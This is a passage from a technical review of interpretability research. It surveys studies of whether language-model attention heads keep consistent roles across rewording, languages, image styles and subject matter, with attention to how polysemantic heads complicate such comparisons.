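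In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) designed prompts to make this method fail by repeating the other name too. One variant puts "Mary was happy" before the second mention of John, so each name appears twice. Another also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" appears three times. In both variants, discarding repeated names leaves no answer, yet GPT-2 small still ranked "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time when her name appeared twice.

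For most heads in the circuit, average attention to the position that matters most for the head's job changed by no more than about 0.05 between the original prompts and the variants. The main exception was L8H6, an S-inhibition head.

However, this stability applies to the circuit running alone, with everything outside it set to average values. In the full model several heads shifted more, including the name movers. Running the circuit alone also blocked every path by which the duplicate token heads could detect the second "Mary". The isolated circuit could only ever discard "John", so it did better than the whole model:

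| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit found for these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The numbers are the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over 200 prompts of each kind.

In the full model, L8H6 split its attention about equally between the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary". This fits a fixed rule, "attend to a repeated name", which selects one name in the original prompts and two in the variants. A researcher who measured only L8H6's attention to "John" would conclude that its role had changed. Two other S-inhibition heads, L7H3 and L7H9, still attended mostly to "John", which may be why the model usually got the answer right.

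Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each variant. Both circuits used the same 26 components as the original and kept all 110 of its connections, with 10 more for each extra "Mary". These circuits reproduced less than 80% of the full model's preference for "Mary", compared with 90% for the original circuit, so other components probably contribute.

Nainani and colleagues started from a known circuit and looked for what they had to add to it. This makes reuse easier to find than it was for Wu and colleagues, whose circuits barely overlapped between templates. The "Mary" variants also keep the sentence that the model has to complete.

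### Instructions or examples

Switching a request for a capital city from an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") to examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:") is a much bigger change of wording. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the heads that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses for each style on 17 simple tasks. They used logit attribution to list the ten words that each head's output raised most. If the list included a word for the task, such as "cities", on at least 10% of the prompts, they called the head a lexical task head. If the list included the answer, such as "Tokyo", they called it a retrieval head.

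On average, the two prompt styles shared 73% of the lexical task heads for a given task. The researchers report that the styles also share retrieval heads, but they show that overlap only as a heat map, without an average. Both comparisons use only prompts that the model answers correctly, so they leave out cases where a change of wording breaks the mechanism.

The output of one lexical task head, L16H25, is stable under rewording but changes with the subject. It writes "cities" for capitals in both prompt styles, but "companies" when the question is who makes a product and "countries" when the question is where a national park is. Its role is the same in all three cases if we describe it as naming the category of the answer, rather than as writing words about cities. A head like this could write "element" in chemistry and "organ" in biology.

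Yang and colleagues also tested whether the lexical task heads' outputs are interchangeable across prompt styles. They averaged the outputs over prompts in one style and inserted them into a bare prompt, "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. Averages from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some of these heads. The method recovered between 10% and 90% of task performance, depending on the task, so other components often account for much of it.

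Wording did change how strongly the heads activated. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer lexical task heads, and activated them more weakly. Amplifying these heads corrected some of the answers and made more retrieval heads write the correct one. A retrieval head can therefore look unimportant under one wording just because the heads before it are weakly activated.

Function vector heads, which also carry information about the task, are much less stable. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, ranked heads by how much their average output on good prompts helps the model when the prompt has no useful task information. They ranked them separately for prompts with examples and prompts with instructions, using up to 50 datasets. The two top-20 lists shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4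 in Llama-3.1-8B.

In a model with 1,024 heads, the overlap expected by chance is 0.4 heads, so an overlap of 4 is well above chance but far from complete. Noise probably isn't the main reason the lists differ, since the top heads for instructions hardly changed when the researchers used longer instructions or a different kind of uninformative prompt. But the uninformative prompts used shuffled answers for the example style and unrelated text for the instruction style, so some heads may appear on only one list because they repair the damage from only one kind of prompt.

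Davidson and colleagues also built task vectors from the top heads for one style of prompt, using those heads' outputs on the other style. Accuracy usually fell less when they used the instruction heads on examples than when they used the example heads on instructions. Some heads that don't rank highly for examples therefore still carry usable information about the task when the prompt contains examples.

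### The same task in another language

Changing the language replaces nearly every word while keeping the meaning. *The Same But Different* (2024) compares the "Mary and John" task in English and Chinese in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. The importance of heads correlated at 0.72 between the two languages, but only at 0.48 between the English version and a different English task. Which heads mattered therefore depended more on the task than on the language, though the exact values are uncertain because the comparison used 50 examples in each language.

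Models seem to use more similar heads for the same task in two languages when both languages need the same operation. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined how five model families choose the verb form that agrees with the subject in 29 languages. The heads were more similar between two languages that both mark agreement on the verb than between pairs in which at least one does not. Many of these heads also attended to similar things in different languages. The results cover only one grammatical rule, and only prompts where the model produced the right form.

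Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, looked for heads that matter in one language and heads that matter in all of them. They studied three models: Aya-23-8B, which its developers built to be multilingual, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They attached a multiplier m to each head's output and measured how the model's loss L, its prediction error on Wikipedia text, responded to small changes in m:

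score of a head = average over texts of |m · ∂L/∂m|, counting only texts where ∂L/∂m < 0

A negative gradient means that strengthening the head would reduce the error. If the product for a head is −0.03, −0.01 and +0.02 on three texts, its score is (0.03 + 0.01 + 0) / 3, or about 0.013. One forward and one backward pass through each text are enough to score every head. But the formula counts texts where the head does harm as zero, so a head that helps by 0.02 on half the texts and hurts by 0.02 on the other half scores 0.01, although its average effect is zero.

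Liu and colleagues looked for language-general heads by taking the top 4% of Aya's heads for each of ten languages and keeping those on every list, which left about 1% of all heads. In Llama, they took the top 19% and were left with about 5%. So roughly a quarter of each language's list was common to all ten, whereas unrelated lists would have almost no heads in common. Removing these heads lowered the average quality score for summaries from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama. Removing the same number of random heads changed the averages by less than a point.

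Even the general heads were not equally important everywhere. In Aya, their removal cost 20 points in Indonesian and less than 2 in Hindi.

For language-specific heads, Liu and colleagues took the top 2% for each language and excluded the general heads. They removed them and measured perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions get worse:

| Model and language | Intact | Random heads removed | The language's own heads removed |
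|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Llama, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral, English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |
| Mistral, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

English had the smallest relative rise in all three models, perhaps because the models learned more redundant ways to process it. Liu and colleagues tested each set of heads on every language, and performance in almost every language dropped most when its own set was removed. The sets excluded the general heads, which makes this pattern more likely. Wikipedia's language editions also differ in the subjects they cover, so some of these heads may respond to topic as well as language.

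To test what the language-specific heads do, the researchers gave the models two conflicting statements about a woman called Alice, such as that she is a scientist (in Chinese) and that she is a teacher (in Hindi), then asked in English what her job was. The models tended to follow the second statement, probably because it was closer to the question. Amplifying the heads for the first language, or switching off those for the second, made the models choose the first statement about 10 percentage points more often and the second about 12 points less often. The heads seem to draw the model towards text in their own language, but they determine the answer in only a minority of cases.

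These heads also affect the language a model writes in. Mistral often summarised foreign-language articles in English, and only 35% of its summaries of Vietnamese articles were in Vietnamese. Switching off the 5% of its heads most important for English raised that share to 100%.

### Heads that help with translation

Choosing the right word in a translation often requires information from an earlier sentence. The German word for "it", for example, depends on the grammatical gender of the noun that "it" refers to. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, studied such cases in four small and medium-sized models translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. They tested four kinds of ambiguity: gender, formality (such as "tu" or "vous" in French), word endings, and auxiliary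 verbs, as in "I did", which in some languages must be translated using the main verb from the previous sentence.

Instead of removing heads, they forced a head to give 99% of its attention to a chosen word and checked whether the model picked the right translation more often. To give a single word a share C of the attention, they replaced its score before the softmax with

s = log( C / (1 − C) × sum of exp(score) over all other positions )

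If that sum is 20, the word needs exp(s) = 99 × 20 = 1,980, which is 99% of the new total of 2,000. The test shows whether a head would help if it attended more to the right place, not whether the model already depends on it. Testing every pair of head and word would have taken too long, so they used gradients to choose the most promising pairs, 3% for gender and auxiliary verbs and 15% for formality and word endings.

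In every model, some heads helped with several languages and kinds of ambiguity, including L18H6 and L18H14 in EuroLLM 1.7B, a model for European languages. Others had narrower roles, such as L20H13 in the same model, which helped with auxiliary verbs in all four languages. Some heads helped with only one language.

For auxiliary verbs, Maka and colleagues found a large overlap in heads between languages, whether they compared attention or gains in accuracy. For gender, the same heads tended to attend to the same kinds of word in each language, but the heads that improved accuracy overlapped much less. The data may account for part of the difference between gender and auxiliary verbs, because the gender tests came from three datasets and the auxiliary-verb tests from one. The gains for formality and word endings were not statistically significant.

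L14H9 in EuroLLM 1.7B attends from the ambiguous word in the translation to the matching word in the English sentence, in all four languages. Yet setting this attention anywhere from 1% to 99% hardly changed accuracy on gender. Other heads that attend to the same word probably compensate for the change.

### Photographs, sketches and clip art

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked models to name the main object in a picture. Removing one head at a time told them little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that takes images and text, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's logit in 80% of cases. They therefore blocked a random 75% of heads from reading the image, 10,000 times per picture, and fitted a linear model to the results:

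predicted logit = b + Σ_h θ_h x_h

Here x_h is 1 if head h has access to the image and 0 if it doesn't, and θ_h is that head's contribution. The formula explained at least 77% of the variation on average in each of ten models, so the heads' effects mostly add up.

The contributions θ grouped pictures by what they showed. The model relied on similar heads for two photographs of dogs even if the dogs differed in size and position, and related objects tended to fall near each other. Kim and colleagues then repeated the analysis in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 300 photographs, sketches and clip art pictures. These again grouped by object, not by style. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot, with no measure of how much style matters, so a small effect of style could be hard to see.

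They also reworded the question in nine ways. The heads' contributions under the new wordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to the originals, where 1 means an identical pattern, and the lowest was 0.91. Some heads contribute to almost every picture, which would raise the average, so it would be more informative alongside the similarity between pictures of different objects.

The heads' outputs changed with the object, as the outputs of Llama's lexical task heads did. L14H29 was among the five most important heads for pictures of a dog, a boat and a doughnut. Its highest-scoring words included "Safari" and "species" for the dog, "marine" and "boat" for the boat, and "chef" and "Toast" for the doughnut.

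### How large are these effects beside a change of subject?

Two of these studies varied both surface and content within one model, and surface mattered less in both. In BLOOM, switching from English to Chinese changed the heads less than switching to another task did. In LLaVA, the object in the picture determined the pattern of heads, and the style had no visible effect. Neither study compares academic subjects, but changing the pictured object from a dog to a doughnut is closer to a change of subject than switching from English to Chinese is.

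Comparisons between studies are much less favourable to a special effect of subject. The overlap between two lists of top heads can be put on a common scale, with 0% for the overlap expected by chance and 100% for identical lists:

| What changed | Top heads shared | Expected by chance | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples to instructions, Llama-3.1-8B (Davidson and colleagues) | 4 of 20 | 0.4 | 18% |
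| Medical to materials-science jargon, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Keng and Sun) | at least 9 of 50 | 2.4 | at least 14% |
| Recognising actions to recognising objects, four video models (Yang, Liu and Nie) | 34 to 57 of 96 | 24 | 14% to 46% |

The jargon figure is a minimum because Keng and Sun discarded components that also did well on general yes/no questions. Their lists also include MLP blocks, not just heads. Even so, changing the prompt's style altered the list of important heads about as much as changing the technical field may have. The low overlap between medicine and materials science is therefore only weak evidence that subject matter determines which heads a model uses.

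Wording could also explain differences between domains in the heads that choose between remembered and copied facts, since turning a statement into a question changed GPT-2's answers about as much as boosting its suppressing heads did. Wording has little effect on some other heads. The circuit for "Mary and John" sentences kept all its components when names repeated, and 73% of lexical task heads were shared between prompts that gave instructions and prompts that gave examples. If heads of these kinds differed sharply between chemistry and biology, rewording alone would be unlikely to explain it.

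## Are the heads used in reasoning independent of subject matter?

Chemistry and biology questions require different facts but share many steps, such as finding a value in the question, comparing two things and drawing a conclusion. Attention heads might therefore come in two kinds: operation heads, which carry out steps that can come up in any subject, and content heads, which hold or move information about particular things. If so, only the content heads should vary with the subject. Two heads in GPT-2 small fit this division, since L10H0 copies words regardless of their meaning and L9H8 maps countries to their capitals.

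### Eight kinds of reasoning step

In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that serve each of eight functions: retrieving information from the question, recalling knowledge, understanding meaning, understanding grammar, calculating, logical reasoning, inference and decision-making. They sampled 750 questions and used GPT-4o to split them into sub-questions that each need one function. For example, a question about a discounted newspaper subscription becomes four sub-questions: the normal price (retrieval), the percentage discount (retrieval), the discount in dollars (calculation) and the final price (calculation). Three annotators checked the sub-questions and their function labels, which left 570 questions and 3,402 sub-questions.

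The researchers gave the sub-questions to six open models and recorded every head's output on up to five of the most meaningful answer tokens. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to predict each sub-question's function from the outputs of all the heads together. On held-out sub-questions, the probe chose the correct function from eight options 83.7% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and at least 75% of the time for every model.

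To score head h for function c, they used the probe's gradient:

I_h(c) = average over sub-questions of ( ∂y_c/∂x_h · x_h )

Here x_h is the head's output and y_c is the probe's score for function c. A head gets a high importance if its output raises that score.

The share of Llama's 1,024 heads above the importance threshold for each function ranged from 3.4% for inference to 6.5% for retrieval. Ma and colleagues conclude that each function depends on a small set of specialised heads. But they chose the heads for further tests with a different cut-off, the point where the ranked importance curve flattens. This gave 59 heads for calculation, 139 for inference and 142 for logical reasoning, so inference went from the shortest list to the second longest. The eight lists have 828 entries in total, so either most of Llama's heads have at least one of these functions or many heads appear on several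 lists.

### Removing and strengthening the labelled heads

The researchers masked heads by multiplying their output by 0.001. They counted an answer as unaffected if it stayed similar to the model's original answer, so the test measures change rather than correctness. When they masked Llama's retrieval heads, only 8% of its answers to retrieval sub-questions were unaffected, compared with 85% when they masked random heads. The gap for calculation was much smaller, 66% against 83%. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, masking the calculation heads changed fewer calculation answers than masking random heads did.

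They also masked the heads for one function and tested another, which is a better test of whether the heads are specialised:

| Model | Heads masked | Retrieval answers unaffected | Recall answers unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Random | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Retrieval | 8.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Recall | 75.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3% | 53.5% |
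| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2% | 30.3% |

In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, each set of heads mattered mainly for its own function. In Llama, the recall heads were fairly specific, but masking the retrieval heads changed slightly more recall answers than masking the recall heads did. By a second measure of similarity, masking the recall heads had the larger effect. Retrieval heads may matter for almost everything because a model has to read a question before it can answer it.

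Masking also reduced correct answers on complete problems. With its calculation heads masked, Llama solved 38 of 100 school maths problems, down from 82. With its retrieval heads masked, it answered none of 49 reading questions correctly, down from 28.

To strengthen a head, the researchers shifted its output along the direction from its average on wrong answers to its average on right ones. Llama's scores then rose only from 82 to 84 on the maths problems and from 28 to 31 on the reading questions. Gains of two or three questions could easily be chance. Qwen3-4B gained the most, going from 25 to 34 on the reading questions.

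### Did anyone test the labels on a new subject?

Ma and colleagues held out a fifth of their data but did not hold out a whole subject. Two of their five datasets contain maths word problems, two contain common-sense questions, and one asks whether a sentence follows from another. None is a science dataset, although a few questions touch on science, such as one about whether countries mint coins from palladium because of its density. The 100 maths problems in the masking test also come from one of the five datasets.

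The functions are also correlated with subject matter. Calculation sub-questions presumably come mostly from the maths datasets, and their answers are usually numbers. In the subscription discount example, the only answer token given to the probe is "36". A head that writes digits would help the probe identify calculation even if the head does no calculation.

*Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take images and text. Its 1,409 questions come from nine datasets, including ScienceQA and MMMU, which contain science questions. In one example, the model calculates an odds ratio from a table in a medical study, and in another it identifies whether a pictured cell is eukaryotic. The researchers trained a separate probe for each head and function, and used the probe's accuracy as the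 head's score for that function.

The study reports no results by subject, so it doesn't show whether a head linked to recall in biology is also linked to it in physics. It probably had too little data to find out. ScienceQA and MMMU supplied 400 of the 2,000 original questions, about 70% of all questions passed checking, and each has about four sub-questions. That would leave roughly 140 science sub-questions for each function, to divide among all the subjects.

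In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the heads with a function served more than one. Jiang and colleagues describe these heads as links between reasoning processes, but the figure is low compared with chance. In their masking tests, they assigned each function the 10% of heads with the highest scores. If the 18% refers to the same lists and the eight lists were unrelated, the expected share of listed heads that appear more than once would be

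(1 − 0.9⁸ − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷) / (1 − 0.9⁸) = 0.187 / 0.570 ≈ 33%

The 18% overlap would then be evidence that the functions share fewer heads than chance predicts. The shared heads could still affect comparisons between subjects, because a head with two functions will seem to change roles if chemistry questions need one function and biology questions need the other.

The masking results varied widely between models. When the researchers masked the heads for recognising objects and scenes in six models, accuracy on questions about photographs fell from 54% to 7% in one model but changed by no more than three percentage points in the other five. Masking the calculation heads cut accuracy on arithmetic questions about pictured shapes by at least 80 points in two models and by 11 in a third. The remaining three lost at most one point, but they had scored 20% or less before masking. Both sets of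 questions come from datasets that the researchers had also used to find the heads, so these results don't test transfer to new material.

### Does a probe find the heads that do the work?

The main objection to both studies is that a probe shows that a head's output contains information about a function, not that the head performs it. Ma and colleagues' importance formula is especially open to this objection because y_c is the probe's score rather than the model's. The formula therefore measures how much the probe relies on a head, which may differ from how much the model does. Both studies also add the average output of a head's layer to the head's own output before probing, so a head's probing result can reflect information from other heads in the layer.

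The masking tests partly address this objection, since masking the heads identified by the probes usually does much more damage than masking random ones. But calculation can depend on a head that fetches the numbers without doing any arithmetic. In Qwen3-8B, masking each set of heads mainly affected the function it was labeled with, which is better evidence that the labels are accurate.

A probe trained on physics sub-questions and tested on biology would show whether the heads' outputs encode the function in the same way in both subjects. If accuracy stayed close to 84%, subject matter and number-like answers would be less plausible explanations for it. Patching outputs between the two subjects would test whether the model can use this information.

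Content and function are also hard to separate in Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. Disabling the layers, heads and neurons associated with recall lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling those associated with reasoning lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. This apparent separation rests on few prompts, since 15% of 30 is only four or five. The recall prompts asked for facts such as capital cities, while the reasoning prompts included translation puzzles in languages such as Chickasaw, so some "reasoning heads" may only be responding to unfamiliar words. The study also classed 74% of the model's heads as consistently specialised for recall, reasoning or a mixture. Ma and colleagues found under 7% per function, so the number of specialised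 heads depends heavily on the definition.

### Rules over arbitrary words

Another way to separate operation from content is to use words unrelated to the operation. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B sequences of random tokens that follow a rule, either ABA or ABB. After seeing two complete examples, the model finished a third correctly 95% of the time.

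The researchers propose that three kinds of head work in sequence:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the words in each example and write which position the third word repeats.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, read this from the earlier examples and predict which position the next word should repeat.
- **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the word in that position and copy it.

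They identified the first two kinds by patching between prompts like these:

- "lamp river lamp, stone paper stone, glove train" (rule ABA)
- "river lamp lamp, paper stone stone, train glove" (rule ABB)

The right answer to both prompts is "glove", but for different reasons. Suppose a researcher copies a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the output carries the word "glove", the answer stays the same. If it carries the rule "repeat the second word", the model should answer "train", which is wrong for both prompts. Patches from the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads shifted the model towards "train". To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words, so that a successful patch had to carry the word itself.

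Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had the same effect only when almost all of the model's heads were removed.

The heads don't discard content completely. Yang and colleagues compared outputs across prompts and found that those of symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads clustered mostly by the word's place in the rule, but also kept some information about which word it was. They suggest this might explain why models reason better about some content than others.

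Like the random-token test for induction heads, this experiment does not show whether the model uses the same heads on meaningful text. For example, when the model looks for a pattern in chemical formulas, it could also rely on knowledge of the elements.

### Heads that encode the task

Symbolic induction heads were almost the same heads as function vector heads. In Llama3-70B, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with the function vector score but only 0.13 with the ordinary induction score.

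A head's function vector score comes from a prompt with shuffled answers, such as "hot: small, big: cold", which no longer shows the model that the task is to give opposites. Researchers replace the head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task:

score = p(right answer, output replaced) − p(right answer, shuffled prompt unchanged)

If the replacement raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.12, the score is 0.07. Like Llama's lexical task heads, such a head could write something different in a chemistry task and a biology task but keep the same role.

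Yin and Steinhardt averaged this score over many tasks, so a head that encodes only one kind of task would rank low, even if it were essential for that kind. They compared the top 2% of heads on this score with the top 2% on the induction score. The two lists had no heads in common in seven of their 12 models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others.

Which heads matter also depends on how researchers measure learning from the prompt. Function vector heads mattered most for accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Except in the smallest models, induction heads mattered more for a second measure, which is how much better the model predicts the 500th token of an ordinary text than the 50th. Researchers comparing chemistry and biology could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which heads transfer, depending on which measure they used.

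A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later declined, but no function vector heads turned into induction heads. The heads that changed may have replaced copying with a more useful operation, or they may have become polysemantic and still copy while also performing other operations. Yin and Steinhardt consider the second explanation less likely, because removing function vector heads with low induction scores still substantially reduces accuracy.

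### Propositional logic

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed subject matter from their prompts by using randomly assigned letters in place of statements. A typical prompt gives "A is True, B is False", defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C, which is true. The prompts cover 11 logical rules, some with an extra step.

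They sorted heads into three roles by what each head attends to. Splitting heads attend to the commas between statements. Transmission heads gather information within one part of the prompt and pass it to the end of that part. Fact-retrieval heads attend from the question or the formula back to the words "True" and "False".

To test the roles, they replaced the outputs of the top heads for each one with average values. For Qwen3-14B, with the facts placed before the formula, the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers changed as follows:

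| Heads removed | 8 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Transmission | −0.34 | −0.72 |
| Splitting | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| Random heads with no role | +0.02 | +0.04 |

In both Qwen3 models, removing heads with a role did far more damage than removing random heads, and of the roles, removing splitting heads usually did the least. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no such separation. Its accuracy on these prompts started at only 60% and fell to about 55% after the researchers removed eight heads, whichever role they came from. Removing 64 heads did no further damage, perhaps because the model was already giving the same answer to nearly every prompt. Mistral-7B started above 99% and fell below 50% when the researchers removed eight transmission or eight splitting heads, but removing random heads also damaged it badly.

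Chen and colleagues suggest that heads have more distinct roles in models for which the task is easier. If one subject is harder for a model than another, the same heads could therefore also seem to have distinct roles in the easier subject and none in the harder one.

All four models processed the facts, the formula and the question at successively later layers, even when the formula came before the facts in the prompt. The order of the steps is therefore more stable than the roles of the heads that perform them. The researchers leave open whether the same organisation appears in ordinary language. Their prompts had no subject matter, so the experiments could not vary it.

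### When the content should not matter

Everyday reasoning questions have both a structure and a subject. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) uses short scenarios, such as one in which a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around. The question is where the painting is now, and the answer is still north. Changing "North" to "South" changes the answer, but changing "painting" to "mountain" should not.

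They made three versions of each scenario with a different relation and three with different content, and estimated how much each head's output would change the answer if it came from one of the altered versions. The main model was Google's Gemma 4 12B. Let m be the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. Each head then has two scores:

- abstraction score = average fall in m when the head's output comes from a version with a different relation
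- content score = average fall in m when the head's output comes from a version with different content

They called a head content-sensitive if its content score was high relative to its abstraction score, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse was true. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers.

The researchers then set the outputs of the top heads of each kind to zero. They mainly measured how well the model's preferences matched the accuracy of 142 people on the same questions. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads weakened the match more than removing random heads did, and removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it least. This ranking held across 15 models. It also held when the researchers measured how strongly the models preferred the right answer, although the statistical evidence for that result was much weaker.

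If reasoning relied mainly on operation heads, the abstraction-sensitive heads should have mattered most. The result suggests that models answering everyday questions depend more on heads that respond to the particular things mentioned. These heads would probably vary between academic subjects, since replacing a painting with a mountain is a much smaller change than replacing an acid with an enzyme.

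But Studdiford and Lupyan drew their random heads from the whole model without matching them by layer, which weakens the comparison. Zeroing an early head disturbs every layer after it, so zeroing content-sensitive heads may do more damage partly because they come earlier, and zeroing abstraction-sensitive heads may do less because they come later. The relation swaps also change the right answer, so some abstraction-sensitive heads may be late heads that write the answer and that other heads can replace when they are zeroed.

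Gemma 4 12B also averaged only 61% accuracy on two-option questions, so it may have had little abstract reasoning to disrupt. The finding may not extend to stronger models, since DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% and resembled people less.

The same design could test directly whether a head is sensitive to subject matter. For example, the correct answer is "second" for the prompt "The first copper sample is heavier than the second. The lighter one is the". Changing "copper" to "zinc" keeps the prompt in chemistry, and changing it to "liver" moves it to biology. Neither change affects the answer. A head that responds to both changes is sensitive to individual words, and one that responds only to "liver" is sensitive to the subject. A head that responds only when "heavier" becomes "lighter" is a good candidate for an operation that works in both subjects.

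## If two domains use different heads, is the computation different?

If a researcher ranks a model's heads on chemistry questions and then on biology questions and gets two different lists, the model may still handle both subjects with the same computation. The lists would imply different computations only if each head did one job and each job belonged to one particular set of heads. But one head can do several unrelated jobs, and different sets of heads can carry out the same computation.

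### One head, several jobs

A head's OV matrix is fixed, but it can respond differently to different inputs. SVD makes this visible by splitting the matrix into channels:

W_OV = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Channel k measures how far the attended vector points along the direction v_k, multiplies that by the strength σ_k, and writes the result along the direction u_k. A head that works in 64 dimensions has up to 64 channels. Suppose two of them each have strength 2, and the attended vector has a component of 5 along v₁ and none along v₂ in chemistry text, but none along v₁ and 5 along v₂ in biology text. The head then writes 10u₁ in chemistry and 10u₂ in biology. These outputs are at right angles, so comparing them would show no similarity, although the same matrix produced both. *Beyond Components* studies channels like these rather than whole heads, because one head can contain several independent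 computations.

A clear example comes from Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a tool that shows what a head attends to across a broad sample of text. They used it on an early-layer head that earlier research had linked to line width, since it helps the model count the characters since the last line break. On ordinary text the head did three things:

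- **Line breaks:** it attends from one line break to an earlier one, which is the behavior already known.
- **Years:** the tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1".
- **Long words:** the tokeniser splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" back to "interpret".

To check that these were separate behaviors, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where it wrote most. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The three behaviors formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs, and few examples fell outside them.

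A head that handles both years and split words would look like a head for years in a history book full of dates, and like a head for joining words in a biochemistry paper full of long technical terms. If a test gave each subject one score, the head would seem to have changed roles when only the mix of jobs had changed. A better test would score each job separately, for instance by measuring whether the head joins split words as reliably in biology as in chemistry.

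Even a separate score can miss details. When Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Their earlier analysis had not suggested this, and a dataset of events before 1980 would not have revealed the 1986 cutoff.

A polysemantic attention head can write the outputs of its different functions in different directions, so later layers can tell them apart from that head alone. A head could therefore do unrelated things in chemistry and biology without the two interfering. A polysemantic MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

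### Several apparent jobs that may be one

A second head in Haiku 3.5 shows the opposite problem. Earlier research had identified it as the head that picks the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples where it was most active in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. Those examples included dialogue between two speakers, and the head was also active when the model had to classify the sentiment of a text.

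Luger and colleagues examined which features the head matched. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponds to a recognisable property, such as "this is the correct answer". In multiple-choice questions, the head matched "about to give an answer" with "correct answer". In other texts the features were entirely different, but the head always matched a sign that the model was about to mention something with a feature marking that thing as relevant. The OV circuit always copied what the head attended to.

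One head can do this because its key matrix maps the various "relevant content" features close together, although they are nearly at right angles to each other in the residual stream. The head therefore treats them as the same, while other parts of the model can distinguish them. For the years behavior of the line-width head, by contrast, the features with the strongest links were all about years.

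Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single job. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and can't describe the job precisely enough to test it on every text. If they are right, the head would have the same role in chemistry and biology even if a researcher found no overlap between the features behind its attention in the two domains.

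A head can also look tied to a subject because of the words it attends to. For a third head in the same model, the tokens that received the most attention were nearly all places, people and sports teams, which suggests a geography head. To test how it handles places, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. Of the cities, the foreign one received the most attention from the country's name 98% of the time.

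The head's weights produce this effect. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the similarity is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero. The head therefore attends more to items that don't belong together than to items that do. The same rule could apply to a halogen in a list of metals, but nobody tested the head outside subjects like geography, and some of its behavior with places doesn't fit the rule.

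Looking only at the tokens can also hide why a head attends to a word. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

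### Different words or different behavior?

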